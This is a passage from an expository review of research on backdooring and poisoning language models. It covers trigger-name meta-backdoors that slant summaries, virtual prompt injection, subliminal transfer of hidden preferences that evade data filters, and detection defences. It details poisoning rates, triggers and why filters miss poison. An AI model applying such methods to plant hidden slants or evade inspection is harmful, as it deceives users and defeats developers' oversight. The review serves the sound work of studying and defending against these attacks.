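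The experiment removed both compensating terms together, so their effects can't be separated directly. But ordinary articles kept their normal sentiment even though nothing in training discouraged positivity, which suggests that the missing L_main(x*, ỹ) caused the collapse. At the opposite extreme, weighting summarising heavily removed the attack. Triggered summaries scored 41.9 on ROUGE-1 and 40.8% on the meta-task, about the same as the unpoisoned model's.

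The judge can also reward output that no reader would. Software adds blank padding after each finished summary so that all the outputs in a batch have the same length. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noticed that a model could score well with the judge by replacing this padding with positive words, so they hid the padding from the judge.

### How strong the slant was

In the version they presented at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mainly targeted BART-base, a summarisation model with 140 million parameters. They trained it on XSum, a collection of about 204,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and tested it on another 11,000. For each test article, they compared the spun model's output with and without the trigger, and ran the unpoisoned model on the article with the trigger. They did the same for GPT-2, a text generator with 124 million parameters,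 and for two small translation models.

All the models in this table have meta-backdoors, and all the scores are for inputs that contain the trigger. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. BLEU is a translation score that, like ROUGE, counts shared word sequences.

| Main task | Attacker's condition | Meta-task accuracy, unpoisoned → spun | Quality, unpoisoned → spun |
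|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Positive | 41.2% → 65.3% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.2 |
| Summarising | Toxic | 31.3% → 48.9% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.3 |
| Summarising | Implies "success" | 14.6% → 43.4% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 38.8 |
| Continuing a text | Positive | 48.3% → 94.4% | Perplexity 26.3 → 29.4 |
| German to English | Change of sentiment | 31.2% → 53.6% | BLEU 39.4 → 32.1 |
| Russian to English | Change of sentiment | 34.5% → 48.1% | BLEU 29.7 → 25.2 |

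In the main experiment, 41% of summaries were positive to begin with. The attack raised this by about 24 percentage points when the trigger was present. Without the trigger the figure was 40.3%, so the slant was well targeted. But the attack changed only a net two-fifths or so of the summaries that had not already been positive. That is far less reliable than a fixed-response backdoor, which works nearly every time. It might still be enough for a propagandist, who needs a tendency across many articles and can tolerate failures.

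The "success" condition used a different kind of judge, an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text supports a given claim. Meta-task accuracy rose more than it did for positive sentiment, but quality also fell more. With "disaster" as the claim, meta-task accuracy rose by 38.3 points to 47.6%. Pseudo-words therefore work with judges that test for more than positive sentiment, although supporting a one-word claim is still a simple condition.

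Translation lost far more quality than summarising. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to the short texts, in which a single changed word can alter the meaning. This fits the earlier argument that a faithful translation leaves little room for a slant. But the translation models and the judge also split text into different tokens, and only about a third of the Russian model's vocabulary matched the judge's, so some of the content was lost. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

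The spun GPT-2 model was also less positive than the unpoisoned model when the trigger was absent. Only 34.8% of its outputs were positive, against 48.3% for the unpoisoned model, so the pressure against positivity on ordinary text had gone too far. The difference was larger for summaries of American patents. The unpoisoned model's summaries were positive 83.6% of the time, while the spun model's were positive 91.7% of the time with the trigger and 44.3% without it. Anyone who knew how an unpoisoned model summarises patents would notice that drop without finding the trigger.

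Results varied for other kinds of text. The positive share rose by 23.5 points on chat dialogues and by 11.6 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On Newsroom, a collection from 38 publishers, it rose by only 2.5 points while ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7, so the attack more or less failed there.

### Which names work as triggers

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a separate positive-sentiment summariser for each of 15 triggers, which included names common in the training articles, rare ones, and joke names that had never appeared in the news. The share of positive summaries ranged from 49.6% with "David Attenborough" to 70.7% with "Mozilla". How common the name was made no obvious difference. "Mozilla" was rare, and the invented "Mark De Man" reached 68.0%, close to the 69.5% for the common name "Twitter". The attack therefore works for a new name with no existing text to learn from, which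 is the case that motivated it.

The triggers that produced about 70% positive summaries lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.0 to 2.4 points, while those that produced about 50% lowered it by less than one point. The names may have suited the attack about equally well, and training may have ended at a different compromise between slant and accuracy in different runs. A single result for each name is too little to be sure.

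### Failures and clumsy sentences

Many articles that mentioned the trigger still got negative summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two main reasons. Some articles are so grim that no coherent summary can be positive. The strength of the slant also depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker can't control because other people write the articles.

When the attack worked, the quality of the slant was uneven. For a test article about flooding in Germany, the model wrote that about 1,000 people had left their homes when the trigger was absent, and that firefighters had rescued four farmers when it was present. The article does mention the farmers, so the second summary is accurate and slants the story purely by selection. Similarly, when summarising an article about a lion that had escaped from a South African park, a summariser with a negative slant included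 the article's detail that a lion had mauled a woman the week before.

Other outputs were crude. The positive version of the lion story began "A badass lion has escaped". The GPT-2 samples use "fantastic" three times in a short passage about the lion and four times in one about a Scottish town, including the sentence "They are being fantastic". GPT-2 had the highest meta-task accuracy in the table, probably in part because of this kind of repetition. Some spun summaries also contained false details. One placed the Scottish town on the banks of the River Clyde, which the article never mentions. Another gave the price of a company takeover as £1.5 billion, although the untriggered summary had called it undisclosed. According to the first version of the work, some triggered outputs were just strings of positive words unrelated to the article.

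Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that propaganda doesn't have to be grammatical, since people share links without reading them. This is reasonable for mass posting on social media. In his October 2022 blog post *Adversarial ML Attack*, Schneier connected the technique to "persona bots", accounts that chat normally in hobby groups and only occasionally post something political. Clumsy wording matters much more in a newspaper's summariser, because an editor who reads "badass lion" will want to know what went wrong.

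### Weaknesses in the two scores

The lion story also shows how little ROUGE measures. The unpoisoned model's summary scored 47.6 on ROUGE-1, while a version trained to be insulting scored 56.2 with "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa". A toxic version that called the lion a rapist scored 52.4. One gratuitous word lowers the score very little as long as the rest of the sentence resembles the human summary.

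The human summaries are a doubtful standard too. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) notes that XSum uses the first sentence of each article as its summary, and cites a finding that 54% of these miss key information. *References Matter* (2025) used other collections, in which several people had summarised the same article, and compared each person's summary with the rest. In one news collection, ROUGE-1 scores for summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on average. An average over 11,000 articles varies much less than a single score, so the 1.5-point drop in the main experiment is probably real, but it is weak evidence of whether readers would find the spun summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with people's preferences about 57% of the time for summaries from ordinary supervised models, and about 50% of the time, the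 same as chance, for summaries from models trained on human feedback. A spun summariser is also trained to satisfy a judge, so ROUGE may be just as uninformative about it.

Meta-task accuracy has a different problem, because the classifier that graded the finished model was also used to train it. The model may have learned the classifier's mistakes as well as how to write positively. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against their own reward model, people's opinion of the summaries fell while the predicted opinion stayed high, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this as a general result of optimising an imperfect score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, concludes that reliable improvement requires evidence of quality that is independent of the score. The model trained without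 compensating terms is an extreme example, since it scored nearly 100% on the meta-task but produced no usable summaries.

The classifiers seem to have been imprecise even before any model was trained against them. The toxicity classifier labelled 31.3% of the unpoisoned model's summaries of BBC news as toxic, a figure few readers would accept. For GPT-2, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried two sentiment classifiers trained on the same restaurant and shop reviews, which rated 48.3% and 39.6% of the unpoisoned model's output as positive. They did not use one classifier to score the model trained with the other, which would have been a useful check, and they left tests with human readers to future work.

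The sentiment classifier also scores the whole summary, not the attitude towards the name that triggered it. A cheerful sentence about rescued farmers counts as positive even if the trigger was the name of the company that caused the flood. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav et al., 2023) dealt with this by using one language model to rate the sentiment towards the chosen topic and another to rate the quality of the answer. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024), which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov co-wrote, similarly counts an attack as successful only if the answer meets the attacker's condition and is also an appropriate response to the user's question, with separate models checking each part. Its attack hides the slant in an image and leaves the model unmodified, so it is not a backdoor. By that definition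 of success, some of the "fantastic" passages would probably have counted as failures.

### From small models to current ones

Model spinning showed that an attacker could train a model to meet a condition on its output without any example outputs, but only on models that are tiny by current standards. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) plants test backdoors in a model with 7 billion parameters, fifty times as many as BART-base. One of them makes the model quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, so its payload is much closer to a fixed response than to a slant.

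Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected newer and bigger models to give better results. Their one test of size gave ambiguous results. A version of BART with 406 million parameters wrote better summaries overall, with or without the trigger, but the slant was slightly weaker, at 61.0% positive, and lowered ROUGE-1 more, by 2.2 points. A larger model should be able to find subtler wording than "badass lion", but this experiment didn't measure subtlety.

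By 2023, the circular problem that made pseudo-words necessary had disappeared, because instruction-following models could write slanted text on request. Yan and colleagues used one to produce their training examples. An attacker with such examples no longer needs to control the loss and only has to get them into someone else's training data.

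## Can poisoned data alone plant a hidden objective, and can filtering stop it?

An attacker who supplies only some of the training examples has less control than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, and the developer may check the examples first. But contributing to a dataset is much easier than taking over a training run. The examples also cost almost nothing to produce once models could write slanted text on request.

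### An instruction that nobody typed

Yan and colleagues called their attack virtual prompt injection. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, such as describing Joe Biden negatively. The backdoored model should answer any question about Biden as if the user had added that instruction, and answer all other questions normally. If X is the set of questions on the topic, p is the instruction and ⊕ joins two pieces of text, the model M should behave like this:

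M(x) = the answer to x ⊕ p if x is in X, and the answer to x otherwise

The poisoned examples pair questions about Biden with answers that a stronger model wrote while following the instruction, and training fits the model to whatever those answers have in common. The instruction itself does not appear in the training data or in later prompts to the trained model.

This is a meta-backdoor with a semantic trigger, like the spun summariser, but the attacker can choose the meta-task more freely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed a classifier for the meta-task, while here the attacker can use any instruction that a capable model can follow.

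Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, by replacing 520 of its roughly 52,000 fine-tuning examples (1%) with poisoned ones. They then had ChatGPT judge the attitude towards the topic in answers to 200 new questions. For comparison, they put the instruction directly in the prompts of the unpoisoned Alpaca and of the stronger model that had written the poisoned answers. The table gives the share of negative answers.

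| Topic | Unpoisoned Alpaca | Unpoisoned Alpaca, instruction typed | Backdoored Alpaca | Stronger model, instruction typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |

The backdoor steered Alpaca more strongly than the typed instruction did, and almost as strongly as the instruction steered the model that wrote the examples. A backdoor targeting Biden barely changed answers about other politicians. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. Flattery was harder to measure because the unpoisoned Alpaca was already positive about Biden 82.5% of the time. The backdoor raised this to 93%.

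On general questions, the backdoored model's answers scored 5.0 out of 10 for quality, against 5.1 for the unpoisoned model. On questions about Biden, the score fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The stronger model's score dropped by about as much when it followed the typed instruction, so the loss of quality seems to come from the bias itself. An evaluator could notice the drop only by asking about Biden.

A few dozen poisoned examples were enough to slant the model's answers about Biden. With 26 examples, 26% of the answers were negative, and with 52, 40% were. Poisoning more than 1% of the training data did not raise the share further, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, cannot be answered with a negative slant.

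Yan and colleagues also planted a fixed response with a semantic trigger. The model was meant to insert the same harmless line of code into any Python program it wrote. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the line appeared in 39.6% of programs, but below about 0.5% the attack did not work at all. The fixed line therefore needed more poisoned examples than the slant, the reverse of what Lamerton and Roger found for their narrow loyalty. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line was hard to learn because it could go anywhere in the program and was unrelated to the request. A slant fits more naturally into an answer about a politician.

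AutoPoison, a related attack from the same year by Shu and colleagues, attaches the hidden instruction to randomly chosen questions and aims to change all of a model's answers. It is not a backdoor because it has no trigger. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, it raised the share of negative answers about Biden to only 10.5%, which shows how much poisoning questions on the chosen topic helps the attacker.

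### Filtering by quality

The poisoned examples pair a question with a slanted answer but leave out the instruction that explains the slant, so the answer is a worse answer to the question. Yan and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every training example and discarded those with low ratings. This reduced the rate of negative answers about Biden and OpenAI to roughly that of a clean model.

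The filter was very wasteful, as it kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples. It also worked much better against criticism than against praise. Multiplying the size of each filtered dataset by its poisoning rate gives the number of poisoned examples that survived out of 520:

| Topic | Negative slant | Positive slant |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 12 |
| Joe Biden | 14 | 106 |
| Abortion | 64 | 83 |

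For the positive slant on Biden, filtering raised the poisoned share of the dataset from 1% to 1.14%, because the rater was slightly more likely to keep a flattering example than an ordinary one. This is a problem for the newspaper, whose attacker wants flattering summaries, and for anyone worried about secret loyalties, which would often show up as favourable treatment.

Of two other defences, adding a request for unbiased answers to every prompt had almost no effect on the sentiment of Alpaca's answers, while adding clean examples about the topic worked better. With poison at 0.5% of the data, an equal amount of clean examples about Biden cut negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%, and twice as many cut them to 13%. But a developer who doesn't know which topic was poisoned would have to cover every subject an attacker might target.

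### Favour with nothing to see

Somebody who knows the topic can at least see this kind of poison, since it consists of slanted answers about Joe Biden. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks made it seem that checking the data could stop them, because so many used odd strings or openly harmful text. It cites *Best-of-Venom*, a 2024 attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues that poisoned the comparisons used in preference training. *Phantom Transfer* instead builds on subliminal learning, in which the training text has nothing to do with what the model learns from it.

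Cloud and colleagues made that discovery in 2025, in an experiment described by Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A teacher model, instructed to love owls, wrote lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. Training a second copy of the same model, the student, on these lists increased how often it named owls as its favourite animal by 48 percentage points. A proof cited by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* partly explains this result. It shows that if the teacher and student started from the same weights, one small enough gradient step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher.

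This would be a limited threat if it worked only between copies of one model, but the evidence conflicts on whether it does. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that lists of numbers did not transfer animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that teacher and student do not need to share starting weights, training corpus, size or architecture.

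Draganov and colleagues transferred a teacher model's preferences between model families using ordinary text. They took the roughly 52,000 questions from Alpaca and collected very short answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer in which a keyword search or a language model found a trace of the favoured entity. The remaining data looked like it was meant to train a model to be concise. In one dataset, the answer to a question about the world's most famous painter is just "Leonardo da Vinci".

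The main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Each control student trained on answers from the same teacher without the favouritism. Draganov and colleagues measured success by asking students 50 variants of "Name your favourite ____" and counting how often they named the entity. They also kept a looser count that included closely related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. They asked about least favourites too, to check whether the student was mentioning the entity more often without favouring it.

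The control students scored near zero, while the scores of nearly all the others rose substantially, including those of GPT-4.1 students trained on Gemma's answers. The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In a later test with other students, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named them 6% and 38% of the time. As a teacher, GPT-4.1 did not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, and Draganov and colleagues suspect that it declined to play the part.

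Two features of these experiments limit what they show about hidden objectives. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, so the attacker wrote every answer in them. Someone slipping examples into another developer's data could expect far less control. The questions also measured only stated preferences. A model that calls Reagan its favourite president might still summarise an article about him fairly, and nobody tested whether these models would act on behalf of the entities they favoured.

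The preference in the main attack has no trigger, so that attack is not a backdoor either. Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoored version, in which hints of Reagan in the prompt made the students favour Catholicism. Half of that dataset was clean. Mentions of Catholicism rose most when the prompt named Reagan and less when it named the United States, so the students learned the condition, though imprecisely. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger for favouring Reagan, worked much worse.

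### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that act on the data before training. One only removed a random tenth of the examples, as a control. The others were:

- counting words that are unusually common in the suspect data, with either ordinary Alpaca answers or a clean copy of the same dataset for comparison
- having a language model judge the examples, either without any knowledge of the attack or with a full description of its method and target
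- having a different model paraphrase every answer
- looking for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the examples, by four methods
- training a classifier on poisoned examples for the same four entities and discarding whatever it flagged.

They first checked that the filters worked. Word counts and the uninformed judge both caught every example of a conventional backdoor whose trigger was a made-up word. The informed judge caught every example in two of the datasets Betley and colleagues used for weird generalization, but word counts missed one of those datasets completely.

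Word counts and both judges each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer*, about the rate at which such filters flag clean examples. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the entity after training on the data that remained after each defence.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
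| Word counts, ordinary comparison | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge, uninformed | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Outliers or clusters (lowest and highest of four methods) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

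Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so chance could easily move a result by ten points, and most of these differences mean little. Paraphrasing is an exception, as it more than halved the rate for three of the four entities here and cut GPT-4.1's rate for Stalin from 33% to 8%, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. The reduction still left a preference that the control students did not have, and paraphrasing did not help for the United Kingdom.

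A few examples in the British dataset contained visible traces of Britain. For instance, the informed judge removed a list of things people forget for a party that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". Removing such examples made little difference, so most of the effect must come from patterns the judge could not detect.

Nobody has identified those patterns. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations in pretraining between an entity and subtle habits of wording. That would explain why the preference passes between model families, and why it passed more strongly through open-ended questions, which give the teacher more choice of words, than through questions with a single short answer. But they also found that students picked up less of the preference from answers produced by adjusting a model's internal activity,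 even though those answers openly praised the entity. This result is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation.

The backdoored version survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The researchers thought the samples still looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

### Count or percentage?

Souly and colleagues planted conventional backdoors and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. This held for backdoors that made the model switch from English to German as well as for those that made it produce gibberish. For the fine-tuning backdoor that made the model give harmful answers, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

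In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, the attack's potency depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones was about as potent as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. If that held for hidden objectives generally, large datasets would be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to supply a sizeable fraction of them.

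The two results come from different kinds of attack. Souly and colleagues always used a trigger, while the dose experiments in *Phantom Transfer* used none. Yan and colleagues used a trigger for their slant but kept the dataset at one size, so their results fit either rule. A third study suggests why the trigger matters.

### When clean data helps the attacker

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that adding clean data to poisoned data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone could not. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

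Clarke and colleagues' main experiment used subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German, even to Michael. Clarke and colleagues then trained a new student on the same lists mixed with 100,000 that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. This student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

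Longer training does not explain this. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps, the student still produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it reached 4% at most. When they held the total at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest with 30% poisoned and disappeared when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

The effect also appeared with payloads broader than answering in German. In one experiment, 600 examples with outdated bird names hardly changed a model. After 20,000 examples with modern names were added, 71.9% of its answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century.

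Another experiment examined inoculation prompting, a safety measure in which developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour together with a prompt that openly asks for it, so that the model will behave well without the prompt. The examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for its tasks. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the training data also included clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%, but answers under the ordinary prompt stayed normal, so the inoculation prompt had become a trigger.

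### A small regression

Clarke and colleagues propose that the model links German to the wrong feature of the poisoned examples. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data can't show which one goes with German. Training tends to make the smallest change that fits the data, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much larger feature of the prompt than one name. The German then never appears in ordinary chats, because nobody there is continuing a list of numbers. Clean lists contain the task without German, which rules out the task and leaves the name.

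They express this as a ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that penalises large coefficients. The fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The penalty acts like extra examples without the trait, where a is the number containing only the task and c is the number containing only the trigger. Because the trigger is a name, which is a smaller feature than the task, c is much larger than a.

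Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to about 0.3, and L jumps to 0.63. Other mixtures give:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
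| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

The experiments mostly follow this pattern. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the German disappeared, as the formula predicts for q = 0. With very few poisoned examples, no amount of clean data made the German appear. Measurements inside the model also fit the pattern, showing that a student trained only on poisoned data shifted slightly towards German on every prompt, with or without the name, but not enough to change its answers.

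The same reasoning may reconcile the two rules about dose, although Clarke and colleagues do not use it for that. When matching clean data is plentiful, the last term vanishes and L depends only on n_p, the number of poisoned examples. This was the case in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, where every poisoned example had a clean counterpart, a harmful request without the trigger that the model refused. The clean data they varied was ordinary harmless instructions, which should matter little.

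Without a trigger, as in the main *Phantom Transfer* datasets, the task is the only feature that can predict the poisoned behavior, and clean examples directly lower its weight in the regression. That weight is n_p/(n_p + n_c + a), which is nearly the poisoned share. With a = 50, it is 0.40 for both of the mixtures that Draganov and colleagues found equally potent. On this account, the strength of a hidden objective with a trigger would depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which is the worse case for large developers. Nobody has yet tested this for an objective as open-ended as a loyalty.

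Clean data about Biden weakened the attack by Yan and colleagues for a compatible reason. Those examples contained the trigger without the slant, so they trained the model not to link the two. Clean examples without the trigger only train the model not to slant its other responses. A developer who dilutes suspect data without knowing the trigger will mostly be adding examples that lack it.

Clarke and colleagues call their regression a simplified hypothesis. It can't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough for one model without any clean data. The experiments also used small models and data that the researchers built themselves. In one setting, risky financial advice, they found no homeopathic effect.

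### What inspection can catch

Reading training examples can expose poisoned data when individual examples are bad. Filters reliably catch strange strings, answers that contradict their questions, and hostile remarks about a named person. They have more trouble with praise, because a warm, well-written answer resembles good data.

A filter also evaluates examples one at a time, while the evidence of poisoning may be detectable only across the whole dataset. The classifier in *Phantom Transfer* put about 30% of examples in the correct one of five classes, compared with 20% for random guessing. That accuracy is too low to pick out individual poisoned examples, but over thousands of examples it would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the dataset. However, the classifier had been trained on poisoned data for the same entities, and the signal is much harder to find without such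 training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity and gradients on data from a prompted teacher did not reveal the hidden trait.

Rewriting the data helps only if the model rewriting it is trustworthy. Gisler and colleagues had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and a strict judge checked that the meaning had not changed. Models trained on these paraphrases named dolphins as their favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than models trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. These preferences had no trigger, and the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

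A cautious developer might instead train a small model on a suspect batch of data and see what it learns. Homeopathic learning shows how this can mislead, since the batch may have no effect until it is combined with the rest of the data. The trial would have to use the full mixture, and it would still reveal a backdoor only if the tester happened to supply the trigger. Lamerton and Roger tested dataset monitoring on a narrow loyalty, but the filters described here were tested only on slants, preferences and fixed responses.

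Knowing where data came from may be more useful than reading it. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model for unwanted traits. This applies to synthetic data, but not to data from web pages or human contractors.

Another option is to examine how the data changes a model's weights. Egan and colleagues fine-tuned one base model separately on datasets for ten different tasks, all written by the same teacher model, and looked for a weight change that was nearly identical across the ten tasks. The hidden trait stayed much the same even though the tasks taught different skills. This let them find and remove animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model without knowing which animal to look for. Their method assumes that the trait is present in everything the teacher writes, and they leave conditional traits, such as backdoors, to future work.

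## Can the attack be detected by comparing outputs or searching for the trigger?

Most users never see a model's training data. A newspaper has only the weights if it downloads a finished summariser, and only the outputs if it uses one through an online service. Such a defender can search for the trigger, or change part of the input and check whether the output changes more than it should. Trigger search is the older approach, and its classic form relies on an assumption that does not hold for slanted summaries.

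### Why a trigger search needs a wrong answer

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for triggers in image classifiers. It takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to pictures of other things. In symbols, it looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures x. Here f is the classifier and t is the label being tested. The mask says which pixels to replace, the pattern says what to replace them with, and λ sets the penalty for replacing many. To make a clean road-sign reader see every sign as a speed-limit sign, the search has to repaint a large part of each picture. If the reader has a backdoor for that label, a patch no bigger than the attacker's sticker may be enough. A label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is therefore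 suspicious.

Searching for a trigger is feasible in an image classifier because it has a short list of labels. Each picture also has one correct label, so a small patch that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs is evidence of tampering. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that defences of this kind assume that each input has a single correct label, that this label is easy to compute, and that the backdoor changes it. A summariser has no list of labels, and a flattering summary may be acceptable, so a defender can't tell from one article and its summary whether the backdoor was active.

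Long outputs make the search difficult even when the payload is a fixed text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token payloads. They adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and payload together, and tested them only on fixed payloads. The average ROC-AUC was 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of clean and backdoored models.

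To find a backdoor that slants summaries, the defender could search for words that make summaries more positive. But the defender would have to guess the attacker's condition correctly, and the search would produce many false leads. If somebody adds "award-winning" to an article, a summariser without a backdoor will probably write a more positive summary too. A word is suspicious only if it changes the tone by more than its meaning justifies, and there is no formula for how much change is justified.

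Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the defender knows the backdoored action and wants to find the semantic trigger. They learned changes to the model's internal activity that produced the action, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A newspaper worried about slanted summaries usually wouldn't know either the action or the trigger.

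### Swapping in names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that tests possible triggers instead of reconstructing the trigger. The defender lists names that somebody might want to promote or attack, such as companies and politicians. For each name, the defender runs the summariser on a set of articles before and after inserting the name. A separate model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The defender then measures the distance between the embeddings of the two summaries of each article and averages it over all the articles.

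Every name changes the summaries a little, if only because it may appear in them. The defence therefore looks for names that cause an unusually large shift compared with the others. It takes the median M of the average shifts, works out how far each name's shift is from M, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. A name with an average shift of x gets the anomaly index

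(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the shifts follow a normal distribution. The defence flags any name with an index above 2.24. Suppose the median shift is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02. A name with a shift of 0.30 has an index of 0.10/(1.4826 × 0.02), or 3.37, so the defence flags it. A name with a shift of 0.25 has an index of 1.69 and passes. Medians are useful here because one extreme name hardly affects them, whereas it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and make its own shift look less unusual.

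The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal, because the distance between outputs grows whether the summaries become more flattering or more insulting. The defender doesn't need the model's weights either, so a social media platform could test a summarising bot that someone else runs.

The test used three spun summarisers with different meta-tasks, all triggered by "Twitter". The candidate triggers were 40 names from the Fortune 500 list of large American companies. The defence correctly identified the trigger and the spun models. "Facebook" also received a high index, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute to its similarity in meaning to "Twitter". A list that included Facebook but not Twitter might therefore still have exposed the attack.

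Three models are too few to show how often the defence would wrongly flag a clean one. If the shifts of harmless names followed a normal distribution, about one name in 80 would exceed 2.24 by chance, and a list of 40 would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false flag. A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to test that name further, which is much easier than the original search. With an ordinary statistical test, a defender who suspected both the right name and the right slant would need only about 65 summaries with the name and 65 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the main experiment's rise from 41% to 65% positive.

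The hard part is finding the right name. The method runs the model on the whole test set for every candidate, so testing 40 names on the 11,332 test articles in XSum would require over 450,000 summaries. Testing 2,000 possible principals would require about 23 million, although a smaller sample of articles should be enough to find a strong slant. The defence also assumes that the trigger is a name or similar phrase that can be inserted into an article. The narrow loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's work appeared only when encouraging extreme action would help one politician, so inserting the politician's name into unrelated articles might not activate it.

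An attacker who knows about the defence could train the model to keep its triggered outputs close to its ordinary ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that one of their compensating terms already does this. Their experiments with different balances between the terms suggest that an attacker who evades the defence this way would lose much of the slant. In one run, triggered summaries scored 41.4 on ROUGE-1, almost the same as the unpoisoned model's 41.7, but only 45.3% of them were positive, well below the main experiment's figure. This evidence is indirect, because ROUGE doesn't measure the distance in meaning that the defence uses. A subtler slant than "badass lion" might change the embedding less and still influence readers.

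### Extracting the trigger from the model

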